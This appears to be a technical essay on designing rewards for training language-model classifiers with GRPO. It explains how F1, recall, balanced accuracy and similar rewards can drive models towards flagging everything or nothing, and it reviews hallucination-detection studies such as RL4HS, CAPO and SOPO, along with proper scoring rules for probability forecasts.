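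*Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (Chzhen, 2019) extends the threshold rule to versions of F1 that weight recall more or less heavily than precision. For F2, a common version that favours recall, the best threshold is at most 20%. As the weight on recall grows, the best threshold approaches zero, where the classifier flags everything.

A perfect classifier still gets the highest F1, so the theorem does not make F1 a bad target for a strong model. The danger is greatest for weak models, because the threshold that maximises F1 rises only as the model gets better at telling violations from other posts. A model whose best F1 is 0.2 should flag any post with more than a 10% chance of being a violation. With fixed penalties for each kind of error, the threshold would not depend on how well the model performs.

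The rule also makes the best label for one post depend on the others. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10% chance of being positive should be flagged if it is the most likely positive in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold about 1/3, so the same item should not be flagged.

They also found the effect in practice, though with linear regression rather than a language model. They assigned subject terms to biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms and chose thresholds to maximize macro F1, the average of the F1 scores of the individual terms. Their model assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. The best F1 for "Platypus" was about 0.0005, but such a low score is hard to notice in an average over thousands of terms. Under micro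 F1, which pools the counts for all terms before computing a single score, the optimal choice for a rare term without useful clues is instead never to predict it.

### Turning F1 into a reward

F1 depends on totals over a whole set of answers and cannot be split into a separate score for each example. *AP-Perf* (2019) calls such metrics non-decomposable. Designers who need a reward for each rollout can work around this in three ways.

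The most literal way to use F1 as a reward is to compute it over a batch. Suppose the software samples eight rollouts for each of 100 posts. The first rollouts for all the posts form one set of 100 labels, the second rollouts form another, and so on. Every rollout receives its set's F1 score as its reward. The push towards flagging everything remains under GRPO, because all the posts share the same eight rewards and therefore the same standard deviation. When GRPO divides by that standard deviation, it cannot change the balance between the classes.

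But F1 is a noisy reward for any single label. If the model catches four of five violations and raises four false alarms, F1 is 0.62, and avoiding one false alarm would raise it to 0.67. Chance differences in the other 99 labels can easily change F1 by more than that. As a result, many correct labels receive negative advantages and many wrong labels receive positive ones.

Another problem with small batches is that they may contain no violations. If the model also flags nothing, F1 is zero divided by zero, and the programmer has to choose a value. *AP-Perf* sets it to 1. At a base rate of 5%, about 36% of batches of 20 posts contain no violations, so under this convention a model that flags nothing earns 0.36 on average, while one that flags everything earns about 0.09. Flagging everything earns more on average only when batches are larger than about 47 posts. If the code returns 0 for the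 empty case, flagging everything earns more at every batch size.

Choosing a threshold or checkpoint by its best F1 on one small sample is also risky. Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier with no information can score high by luck if it flags a single example that happens to be positive. The chance of this does not shrink until the sample exceeds about (1 − b)/b² examples, where b is the base rate. That is 380 examples at a base rate of 5% and 9,900 at 1%. Flagging almost nothing may therefore look better in a team's validation results even though flagging everything has the higher expected F1.

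A reward can also depend on other metrics computed over the batch. In the blog post *GRPO Judge Experiments*, kalomaze trained Qwen2.5 models to pick the better of two texts, one of which another model had subtly corrupted. The reward for a correct choice was multiplied by the fourth power of batch accuracy. The post reports no collapse to a constant answer and says that the scaling was not rigorously compared with alternatives. In standard GRPO this multiplier would cancel if only the choice were rewarded, since all correct rollouts in a group share it. But correct answers also earned bonuses for format and length, so the multiplier changed the weight of the choice relative to those bonuses. At 50% batch accuracy the multiplier is 0.06, well below the format bonus of 0.2.

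The second approach is to compute F1 separately for each input, which makes sense when one input has many possible labels. *Direct optimization of F-measure for retrieval-based personal question answering* (2018) did this before language models were trained with GRPO. It trains a network to predict which stored memories are relevant to a question. Each training batch contains one question and all its candidate memories, so F1 can be computed over those memories. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) trains a model to assign diagnosis codes to medical records. It evaluates the model with micro F1 over the whole collection, but rewards each rollout with the F1 between its list of codes and the correct list, or with 0 if the output is unreadable.

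Different rollouts for the same record can now earn many different scores, so GRPO can compare them even when no list is perfect. The threshold rule still applies approximately within each record. If the model can reach an F1 of about 0.4 on a record, adding any code with more than a 20% chance of being right raises the expected reward. Uncertain models will therefore tend to list too many codes, but not the entire code book, because the score falls as they add improbable codes.

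When each input has a single yes-or-no label, F1 computed per input no longer balances precision against recall. A caught violation scores 1, and a missed violation or false alarm scores 0. When the model correctly leaves a harmless post alone, F1 is zero divided by zero, so the scoring code has to supply a default. If the default is 1, the reward is ordinary accuracy. If it is 0, the model gets no reward on harmless posts whatever it does, and the reward counts only caught violations. This default can therefore determine which constant answer training favours. The same choice arises in hallucination detection, where a text may contain no errors to mark.

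The third approach replaces F1 with fixed payments for each kind of outcome. *Learning What to Remember* (2026), which trains the memory of a document-reading system, derives such payments by approximating F1 with a straight line around the performance of an existing model. If that model has an F1 of F, a true positive is worth 2(1 − F) and a false positive or a miss costs F, all divided by the same constant. Catching a violation instead of missing it is then worth 2 − F, so relative to a catch, a false alarm costs

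F / (2 − F).

For a classifier with an F1 of 0.62, this penalty is about 0.44. For a model that flags everything, F1 is 2b / (1 + b), where b is the base rate, and the penalty is exactly b, or 0.05 at a base rate of 5%. This is slightly too low to make such a model stop flagging, as the next calculation shows.

### The price of a false alarm

Consider a reward that pays 1 for a caught violation, 0 for a missed violation or a harmless post left alone, and −c for a false alarm. Flagging nothing earns 0. Flagging everything earns b − c(1 − b) per post on average. So flagging everything beats flagging nothing whenever

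c < b / (1 − b).

The break-even penalty for a false positive is 0.053 at a base rate of 5%, 1 at 50%, and 9 at 90%. A model without information that flags a share q of the posts at random earns q times as much as one that flags everything, so either flagging everything or flagging nothing is always at least as good as any mixture of the two. For a model that already flags everything, F1 implies a penalty equal to the base rate b, which is always below break-even, so F1 doesn't reward the model for flagging fewer posts until it can tell some of them apart.

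With c = 0, the reward is recall. Every rollout for a harmless post earns 0, so under GRPO those groups produce no updates. Updates come only from violating posts, and each one makes "violation" more likely. For a model with no information, the expected update to its logit for "violation" is b√(q(1 − q)), which is positive at any base rate. When violations are rare, the drift towards "violation" is slower but does not reverse. Only something outside this reward, such as a penalty for diverging from the reference model, can counteract it.

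A model can keep flagging harmless posts even when it has a clue that perfectly separates them from violations. Suppose its logit for flagging a post is a bias shared by all posts plus a learned weight times the clue, which is +1 on violations and −1 on harmless posts. Updates from violations raise the bias and the weight equally, so the logit rises on violations but stays the same on harmless posts. If the model started at even odds, it learns to catch every violation but still flags half of the harmless posts.

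A recall reward is easy to spot in the logs. At a base rate of 5%, the responses within each of at least 95% of groups all get the same reward from the first step, so those groups provide no learning signal. The collapse rate proposed in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* would reveal this immediately, and a breakdown by true label would show that none of the signal comes from harmless posts.

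Adding a price changes the outcome abruptly. As soon as c is above zero, harmless posts have two reward levels, 0 and −c, and GRPO's standardization removes the size of the gap. The model then receives the same advantages as under a plain right-or-wrong reward and drifts to the majority label, whatever price the team chose. Without standardization, the drift follows the reward:

| Base rate | Price c | Average reward for flagging everything | Standard GRPO drifts towards | GRPO without standardization drifts towards |
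|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +0.050 | Flag everything | Flag everything |
| 5% | 0.04 | +0.012 | Flag nothing | Flag everything |
| 5% | 0.10 | −0.045 | Flag nothing | Flag nothing |
| 60% | 2.00 | −0.200 | Flag everything | Flag nothing |

Flagging nothing earns 0 in every row. In the second and fourth rows, standard GRPO drives an uninformative model to the constant policy with the lower reward. If a model flags everything, its team should therefore check the reward first when c is zero, and the algorithm first when c is well above its break-even value.

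### Has a trained language model actually done this?

A search of papers on vulnerability detection, phishing, fraud and guardrails found none that reports the task, model, reward, base rate and results of a run in which a language model trained on an F1 or recall reward ended up labelling everything positive. The search did not cover toxicity, medical triage, answer verification, theses or forum posts, so a case may well exist there. For now, the prediction rests on the theorem and arithmetic above.

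In *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes a collapse under an F1-only reward. The model was a 4-billion-parameter search agent that looks up information and answers questions, and F1 measured how far its answer overlapped with the reference answer. The task had no positive class to over-predict, so this is not an example of a model labelling everything positive. With all other reward terms removed, the agent issued more and more redundant searches, its gradients shrank, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. Verma argues that a single reward offers only one direction of improvement, and that learning stops when that direction is exhausted.

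In the clearest documented collapse of a classifier, the model learned to label everything negative. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, so about half the examples were positive. The reward required the model to name the correct type of flaw, and it learned to call every sample safe. Naming the right flaw is much harder than saying that there is none, so "vulnerable" answers rarely earned the reward even when the code was vulnerable. A classifier can therefore collapse even with balanced classes if it is much harder to earn reward for one label than for the other.

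A model can also settle on a constant answer in the middle of the range. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), a model had to predict how people choose between two options. In some GRPO runs, it ended up giving the same short calculation and predicting 50% for every problem. Several fixes failed before leaving out reward normalization worked, which suggests that the algorithm was at least part of the cause.

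Models may strongly favour one label before any reinforcement learning. *RELIC* (2025) asked models to decide whether a string of symbols follows a given grammar. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano labelled nearly all strings of length 50 positive, while the larger gpt-4.1 labelled most strings negative at every length. These models were only prompted, so the bias did not come from a reward used in this test. If a classifier labels everything positive after training, a team needs to know how often the starting model chose that label before blaming F1.

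One reason for the lack of cases may be that teams often use F1 to evaluate a classifier but reward something else. In *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on transactions from a Chinese payment company with GSPO, which uses the same standardized advantages as GRPO. The reward depended on whether the final verdict was correct, but they reported gains in F1. If fraud is a minority of the training data, such a reward favours answering "not fraud" when a model cannot tell the transactions apart.

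### Penalties that teams have tried

Designers seem to expect over-flagging, since several penalise it in their rewards. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) trains a model to extract signs of an attack, such as suspicious addresses and files, from malicious scripts. The reward has separate terms for precision and recall. To stop the model from raising its recall score by listing everything it can find, the reward divides the recall term by 1 + 0.65 × the number of false positives. With perfect recall, one false positive cuts the term from 1 to 0.61, and ten cut it to 0.13.

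This penalty grows more slowly than the number of errors. The first false positive lowers a perfect recall term by 0.39, but the eleventh lowers it by only about 0.01. A model that already lists many wrong items therefore gains little from this term by removing one of them, so the separate precision term has to provide most of the incentive.

Other teams penalise misses more heavily than false alarms. *SA-DRL* (2026) uses deep reinforcement learning to detect ransomware, though its classifier is not a language model. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, −2 for a miss and −0.5 for a false alarm. Compared with the study's other reward, this cut the rate of missed attacks by 43% and raised the false-positive rate by only 0.20 percentage points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Phishing Detection with Transformer-Based Semantic Features* (2025) uses the same two penalties for phishing links.

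*SA-DRL* gives +1 for a correct answer, −2 for a missed attack and −0.5 for a false alarm. Compared with answering correctly, the model loses 3 points for a miss and 1.5 for a false alarm, a ratio of 2 to 1, although the penalties themselves differ by 4 to 1. The model therefore earns the most by flagging anything with more than a one-in-three chance of being ransomware. A model that cannot tell the classes apart does best by flagging everything once the base rate of ransomware exceeds a third. Teams that set only the penalties can easily misjudge this trade-off.

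*SA-DRL* is encouraging evidence that unequal penalties work, but its results do not carry over directly to GRPO. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production safety filter that is trained with SFT and, when the results fall short, repaired with GRPO. The GRPO reward penalizes misses more than false alarms and scales each example's penalty by how often the model gets it wrong. If advantages are standardized within each group and the only possible outcomes are a correct or a wrong label, the standardization cancels both adjustments.

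Even when the algorithm applies the false-positive penalty c as intended, the penalty cannot rule out both constant policies. An uninformative model does best by flagging everything if c is below break-even, and by flagging nothing if c is above it. The break-even penalty also depends on the base rate. Suppose a team sets c to 0.5 on a training set with 20% violations, where break-even is 0.25. If the team then collects new data in which half the posts are violations, break-even rises to 1, and the same reward favours flagging everything.

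### Balanced accuracy and Matthews correlation

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. Any constant policy gets every example right in one class and wrong in the other, so it scores 0.5 at every base rate, the same as a coin flip. Unlike F1, balanced accuracy splits into rewards for individual examples. If the base rate is b, the reward for a correct label is 1/(2b) on a violation and 1/(2(1 − b)) on a harmless post. At a base rate of 5%, these rewards are 10 and 0.53. Standard GRPO cancels this weighting too, unless the team applies it after standardization.

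Like resampling to equal class sizes, these weights still allow an uninformative model to reach a constant answer by chance. They can also produce far too many false alarms. The earlier classifier, which catches 40 of 50 violations among 1,000 posts and raises 40 false alarms, has a balanced accuracy of 0.88. A second classifier that catches 45 violations with 95 false alarms scores 0.90, although only 32% of its flags are correct, against 50% for the first. Balanced accuracy rewards flagging any post whose chance of being a violation is above the base rate, which here is 5%.

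The Matthews correlation coefficient compares the same two classifiers more sensibly if precision matters. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the formula

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and TN are the counts of true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN the counts of false positives and false negatives. It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for perfect agreement. The first classifier scores 0.61 and the second 0.50. For a constant policy the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the usual convention is to score it 0.

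This coefficient is difficult to use as a reward for the same reason as F1, because it is calculated over a whole set of labels. It is also very noisy when the policy is nearly constant. In a batch of 100 posts with five violations, a model that flags nothing scores 0. If it flags one post at random, it scores 0.44 if the post is a violation and −0.02 if it is harmless. The scores from random flagging average zero over many batches, so they don't push the model towards flagging everything or flagging nothing, but a few lucky labels dominate the updates.

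Published uses of the coefficient mostly avoid this problem by scoring entire classifiers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* uses it to choose training settings for a small text classifier. *SAGE* (2026) has a language model write training scripts for fraud detectors, then selects the best detector using a combined reward that includes F1 and the Matthews coefficient. The coefficient suits this purpose because each script produces a complete set of predictions to score. Neither use shows that the coefficient would work as a reward for individual rollouts.

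Macro F1, which averages the F1 for violations and the F1 for harmless posts, is also an unsafe substitute. When 5% of posts are violations, flagging everything scores 0.05 and flagging nothing scores 0.49, so the best constant answer is the majority label again.

### Scoring constant policies before training

A team can find many of these problems before training by assigning the same answer to every input in the labelled training set and running the reward code on the result. This needs no language model and tests the actual code, including its defaults for empty cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 posts with 50 violations, alongside those for the classifier that catches 40 violations and raises 40 false alarms.

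| Reward | Flag nothing | Flag everything | Useful classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |
| +1 correct, −2 miss, −0.5 false alarm | 0.85 | −0.43 | 0.91 |

Recall fails because flagging everything scores higher than the useful classifier. Accuracy gives the useful classifier no advantage over flagging nothing, a problem that *SAGE* also describes in fraud detection. Under F1, the useful classifier scores well above both constant policies, but the theorem predicts that an uninformative model trained on F1 will flag everything. The team therefore also needs to score the untrained model. If its F1 is close to 0.10, the model can't yet do better than flagging everything, and it may need a round of SFT before reinforcement learning.

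The same check applies to deployment targets. The safety filter in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* needs an F1 of at least 95 out of 100 before release, among other conditions. A filter that blocks everything would reach that score on any test set in which more than about 90% of the prompts are harmful, but would score 67 on a balanced one.

The list of constants should include every answer that the output format allows, such as "unsure", a probability of 50% or an empty response. A plausible score can favour more than one of them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) looks for the first mistake in a worked solution by maximizing a score computed by a language model. In preliminary experiments, the score favoured two degenerate labellings, one that marked the first step of every solution as wrong and one that found no mistakes in any solution. The paper adds a correction term that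 limits how many solutions can receive either of these answers.

Such a correction covers only the answers someone thought to exclude, and the check is limited in the same way. A model could flag every long post and no short ones, much as gpt-4.1-nano did with strings of symbols, and still match none of the constant answers on the list. The check also tests only the reward, so it cannot detect that standard GRPO cancels the team's cost weights. Detecting that requires a short training run that logs the share of positive labels separately for violations and harmless posts.

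## Hallucination detection and the reward for finding nothing

An F1 reward encourages an uncertain model to flag everything, but it can instead encourage the model to flag nothing, depending on the score that the code gives an empty answer. The best-documented case comes from hallucination detection, in which a model reads a text written by another model and marks whatever the source material does not support. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called RL4HS, reports that a detector trained with GRPO and an F1 reward drifted towards marking nothing.

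### The RAGTruth data

RL4HS learns from the dataset in *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which contains 17,790 responses from six language models. The models answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarized news articles and wrote descriptions of businesses from structured data. Annotators marked every stretch of text, or span, that contradicted the source or added something the source did not contain. At least one such span appears in 43.1% of the responses. This section calls those responses faulty and the rest clean. The faulty share is 29.1% for question answering and 68.6% for the business descriptions.

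In one example, the best ultrasound pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks of pregnancy according to the source, but the response gives 20 to 32 weeks. The annotators marked the phrase "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", though someone else might have marked only the numbers. Two annotators labelled each response. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses but only 78.8% of the time on spans, so it is easier to tell that a response is faulty than to mark exactly where.

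The detector in RL4HS reasons step by step and then lists the unsupported passages, leaving the list empty if it finds none. Before training, Su and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Asking for reasoning did not help when the model had only one attempt, but it helped a great deal when they counted the best of many sampled answers. The model could therefore already produce some good answers, which reinforcement learning requires. They then trained the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions with reinforcement learning, without SFT first, using groups of 16 sampled answers.

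### What an empty list earns

The reward, span-F1, counts characters. If the model marks P characters, the annotators marked G, and the two sets share O characters, then

span-F1 = 2 × O / (P + G).

The annotators' span in the ultrasound example is 58 characters. A model that marks only "20 and 32 weeks" (15 characters) earns 2 × 15 / (15 + 58), or 0.41, although it has found exactly the numbers that are wrong.

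When the model returns an empty list for clean text, the reward formula gives zero divided by zero, so Su and colleagues set the reward to 1. Any flag on clean text earns 0, as does an empty list on faulty text. The full reward is much easier to earn on clean text, where the model only has to return an empty list, than on faulty text, where it has to reproduce the annotators' boundaries.

A policy that always returns an empty list would get an average reward of 0.57 on RAGTruth, because 57% of the responses are clean. A policy that marks every response from beginning to end gets zero on clean responses. If a tenth of the characters in each faulty response are unsupported, it gets 0.18 on those, for an average of 0.08. The special case for clean responses therefore makes always returning an empty list the better of the two constant policies.

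It also affects a model that has some idea of where the errors are. Suppose a response is faulty with probability s, and the model's flags on faulty text earn f on average. An empty list then earns 1 − s and a flag earns s × f, so flagging pays only if

s > 1 / (1 + f).

The threshold is 50% for a model that always marks the exact span, 64% for one whose flags score 0.56 on average, and 83% for one whose flags average 0.2. Under this reward, the worse a model is at locating errors, the more probable an error must be before flagging a span earns more than reporting nothing.

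To evaluate their models, Su and colleagues pool the characters of all the test responses for a task and compute a single F1, to which a correct empty list adds nothing. By the threshold rule for F1, a model whose best pooled score is 0.56 should mark any text with more than about a 28% chance of being unsupported. The training reward favours far more caution about marking text than this metric does.

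### Two groups of eight

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages separately for each response. Suppose the model samples eight answers for a clean response and eight for a faulty one:

| Response | Answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Clean | 6 empty lists | 1 | +0.58 |
| Clean | 2 flags | 0 | −1.73 |
| Faulty | 1 flag, mostly on the error | 0.6 | +2.5 |
| Faulty | 1 flag, partly on the error | 0.2 | +0.5 |
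| Faulty | 2 flags in the wrong place | 0 | −0.5 |
| Faulty | 4 empty lists | 0 | −0.5 |

The clean group has the same six-to-two split as the earlier moderation example, so its advantages are the same. Rewards in the faulty group have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Across both groups, the average advantage is −0.24 for the six flags and +0.15 for the ten empty lists. Training on these two groups makes flagging less likely overall, even though this model already flags faulty text twice as often as clean text.

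Two of the flags on the faulty response mark the wrong place. They correctly indicate that the response contains an error, but they get the same negative advantage as an empty list. If every flag on the faulty response had received a reward of 1, each would have had an advantage of +1, and the average advantage of flags across the two groups would have been +0.09.

Su and colleagues measured the same pattern in the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. On all three tasks, answers that reported no hallucination had a higher average advantage than answers that reported one. Most of what the untrained model flagged was supported by the source, and incorrect flags should have negative advantages, so this measurement alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The change in recall during training is stronger evidence.

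They attribute the bias to the way span-F1 interacts with GRPO's normalization. The example suggests that most of the bias comes from the reward, and that standardization reduces it. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages of the flags add up to −1.5 on the clean response and +0.4 on the faulty one. With it, they add up to −3.46 and +2, which is less lopsided because dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the small rewards in the faulty group. But standardization cannot make up for the unevenness of those rewards. If all four flags had earned 0.2, their average in the example, each would have had an advantage of +1, the same as if they had all earned 1.

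The drift can also reinforce itself. Suppose the model flags one response in ten, and half of its flags on faulty text overlap the error. A group contributes nothing to training when all its outputs earn the same reward. In groups of 16, this happens for about 19% of clean responses, because every list is empty, and for about 44% of faulty ones, because a misplaced flag earns the same 0 as an empty list. As flags become rarer, faulty responses stop contributing to training before clean ones do.

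### Scaling the advantage instead of the reward

Su and colleagues point out that the obvious fix, lowering the reward for a correct empty list below 1, has no effect under standard GRPO, because the group of responses to a text without hallucinations contains only two reward levels, so standardization cancels the change.

Their solution, Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), multiplies every advantage on a clean response by 0.5 after standardization and leaves the advantages on faulty responses unchanged. They chose 0.5 on validation data. In the example, each flag on the clean response now has an advantage of −0.87. The average over all six flags rises from −0.24 to +0.04, and the average for empty lists falls from +0.15 to −0.03, so the two averages are nearly equal.

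CAPO's factor of 0.5 corrects for a difference in difficulty between the classes, which remains even when they are the same size. Su and colleagues had already corrected for class imbalance by giving faulty examples extra weight so that both classes counted equally.

They also tried removing standardization, as Dr. GRPO does, so that a smaller reward for a correct empty list would have an effect. The table gives their results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the three tasks:

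| Training method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| CAPO | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, correct empty list earns 1 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 53.1 |
| Dr. GRPO, correct empty list earns 0.5 | 62.2 | 49.4 | 54.7 |
| Dr. GRPO, correct empty list earns 0.1 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 52.5 |

Lowering the reward for an empty list raised recall from 45.8 to 52.3 and cut precision from 64.1 to 53.6. Su and colleagues describe the opposite effect in their text, but these are the numbers they report, and the direction is the one expected from the arithmetic. With the reward left at 1, removing standardization slightly lowered recall compared with GRPO, as expected if standardization softens the bias.

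They conclude that rescaling the reward cannot solve the problem and that GRPO's normalization is crucial, which seems too strong. When a correct empty list earned 0.5, Dr. GRPO scored 54.7, slightly above standard GRPO and 1.2 points below CAPO. They report only three reward values, and in the two-group example the pushes towards and away from flagging balance at about 0.27, in the untested gap between 0.1 and 0.5. CAPO has the best F1 in the table, but Dr. GRPO with a rescaled reward is a reasonable alternative for a team that prefers to drop standardization.

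### A drift, and how large it was

Su and colleagues describe GRPO as defaulting to empty lists, which severely reduces recall. During training, recall under GRPO gradually fell while precision stayed high, whereas recall under CAPO stayed stable. But GRPO's final average recall was 47.3, compared with 47.0 for SFT and 12.3 for the untrained model. A model that always returned an empty list would have a recall of zero. The reported scores may somewhat understate the decline under GRPO, since they come from the checkpoints that did best on validation data and so exclude any later drop.

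The gain from CAPO is also uneven, with nearly four fifths of the average improvement coming from business descriptions. On that task, F1 rose from 56.3 with GRPO to 60.4 with CAPO, and the standard deviations were only 0.5 and 0.3. The task has the most faulty responses and is the only one on which GRPO's recall was below SFT's (48.8 against 51.5). On question answering, F1 rose from 55.0 to 56.4, but the standard deviations were 2.4 and 4.4, so the difference could easily be chance. On summarization, F1 fell slightly, from 51.2 to 50.9.

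Some models mark very little even without training on this reward. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Su and colleagues only prompted, had an average recall of 9.0. GPT-5 marked too much, with a recall of 71.2 and a precision of 30.0.

Reinforcement learning improved the detector overall. CAPO beat SFT by 5.8 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.9 points at 14 billion. The improvement was in locating errors. When Su and colleagues scored the models only on whether a response was faulty, SFT and CAPO tied at an F1 of 77.1 for the smaller model and were 0.1 points apart for the larger one. For a team that needs only a yes-or-no verdict, these results give no reason to prefer reinforcement learning.

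The reward also depends only on the final list. Su and colleagues describe their model's learned reasoning as faithful, but in one of their examples the model reads 23:00 as 9 p.m. and then flags opening hours that were correct. In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that the errors of reasoning-based detectors were strongly associated with reasoning that did not quote the source. They require the model to quote the relevant passage at each verification step, and report better span detection on RAGTruth and a second dataset.

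### Can one number score a list of spans?

CAPO changes how much each response counts but keeps span-F1 as the measure of a good answer. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, argued that span-F1 is itself a problem because it combines in one number whether the boundaries are right, whether the model marked all the unsupported content, and whether that content is really unsupported. In a short span, they note, being off by one token can cut the score from 1.0 to 0.2. This would happen if the only error were the digit in "5 percent" and the model marked the whole phrase, which is nine characters instead of one.

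Different mistakes can also earn the same score. An answer that marks half of an unsupported passage and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. An answer that marks the whole passage and an equally long stretch of good text has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Both get an F1 of 0.67, so if they are in the same group they get the same advantage, although one should have marked more and the other less. GRPO can still learn from the group if it also contains an answer with better boundaries, since that answer scores higher than both. The ambiguity matters most on hard examples, where no sampled answer is good.

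Socratic Guided Policy Optimization (SOPO) adds a teacher model to training. When the detector's answer scores below 0.6, the teacher sometimes intervenes. The teacher is given the correct answer but instructed not to reveal it. It points out the first faulty step in the detector's reasoning and asks a guiding question, and the detector tries again, for up to six attempts. The rollout's reward is the average span-F1 of its attempts, reduced by 20% for each attempt after the first to discourage reliance on hints. At test time, the detector has one attempt and no teacher.

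Dong and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and compared SOPO with their own versions of the earlier methods. All the reinforcement learning runs started from the same SFT checkpoint. The last column gives the share of faulty responses in which the detector marked anything at all:

| Training method | Span-F1 | Precision | Recall | Faulty responses flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
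| SFT | 58.7 | 57.5 | 59.9 | 86.0% |
| GRPO | 60.2 | 66.4 | 55.1 | 80.5% |
| CAPO | 60.4 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 84.8% |
| SOPO | 63.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 81.9% |

These scores pool the three tasks, whereas Su and colleagues averaged the three task scores. Dong and colleagues recalculated the earlier results by pooling, which raises the 7-billion-parameter CAPO model's score from 55.9 to 56.9.

The last column measures the drift towards empty lists more directly than span recall does, and it supports Su and colleagues' argument more strongly than their averages do. GRPO returned an empty list for 19.5% of the faulty responses, compared with 14.0% for SFT. The gap was wider on summaries, at 40.2% compared with 28.9%. CAPO recovered most of the loss overall, as it was designed to, but its span-F1 was only 0.2 points above GRPO's.

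SOPO had the best span-F1 because it was better at marking the right characters in the responses it flagged. But it left more faulty responses unflagged than CAPO or SFT, so a team that wants every faulty response to reach a human reviewer would miss fewer with CAPO. However, 88.0% of the responses SOPO flagged were faulty, compared with 83.0% for CAPO.

The improvement in span-F1 looks real for these particular models. Over ten test runs per method, SOPO averaged 63.3, CAPO 59.8 and GRPO 59.5, and the 95% interval for SOPO's lead over CAPO runs from 1.5 to 5.8 points. However, Dong and colleagues selected these runs by span-F1. They also trained only one model per method, so the interval does not include variation between training runs.

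The results less clearly confirm the criticism of single-number rewards. SOPO still trains on span-F1, with the same value of 1 for a correct empty list, and GRPO still standardizes it. The teacher adds written feedback, which helps the model sample better answers for the reward to compare. The kind of feedback also matters, since span-F1 was only 59.5, below plain GRPO, when the teacher gave its analysis without a question. The boundary problem should be worst on short errors. SOPO helped little on the shortest spans, which were mostly wrong numbers and dates, but on the next shortest it raised the average score from 0.31 with GRPO to 0.56. Each of these bands covers only half a percent of the data, so a few responses could account for the difference.

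Dong and colleagues also object to CAPO's scaling, but their objection does not apply to it. If a factor multiplies advantages after standardization and varies with the reward, the advantages in a group no longer average zero, which can destabilize training. They saw this when they applied their own penalty for extra attempts after standardization. CAPO multiplies every advantage in a clean group by the same 0.5, so the average stays zero.

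Other designs change what the reward measures. *HalluScope* (2026), which diagnoses hallucinations in models that handle images as well as text, adds separate terms for output format and error type, but GRPO still receives the combined score as one number. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) replaces span-F1 with a reward for a correct yes-or-no verdict, because the small model that generates its training examples cannot reliably label the spans. Flagging a faulty response then earns the same reward as leaving a clean one alone, which removes the asymmetry, but the reward no longer depends on whether the detector marks the right passage.

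## Probability forecasts that GRPO pushes to the extremes

A classifier can also output a probability, which its operator then converts into a label. If a missed violation is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator flags every post with more than about a 3% chance of being a violation, and the training reward doesn't need to weight the two errors differently. This works only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 10% of the posts it rates at 10% are violations. Proper scoring rules give the best expected score for reporting the true probability, but a model trained on one with standard GRPO can still end up giving every post a probability near 0% or 100%.

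### Scores that favour the true probability

Suppose an event has true probability p and the model forecasts f. The log score pays log f if the event happens and log(1 − f) if it does not, so on average it pays

p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The slope of this average with respect to f is (p − f) / (f(1 − f)). It is positive when f is below p and negative when f is above p, so the average peaks at f = p.

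The Brier score is the squared error of the forecast, and a designer who wants a reward puts a minus sign in front of it. The model then gets −(1 − f)² if the event happens and −f² if it does not. The average works out as

−(f − p)² − p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is largest at f = p. Both scores are therefore strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that the true probability has a better expected score than any other forecast. A 99% forecast for something that doesn't happen loses 4.61 points under the log score and 0.98 under the Brier score. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the log penalty has no limit, so programmers usually restrict how close to 0 or 1 a forecast can get.

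Some plausible rewards are not proper. Suppose the reward for a forecast f is f when the event happens and 1 − f when it does not. If the event's true probability p is 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.58, while a forecast of 1 gets 0.70. The average reward changes with f at a constant rate of 2p − 1, so the best forecast is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below 0.5.

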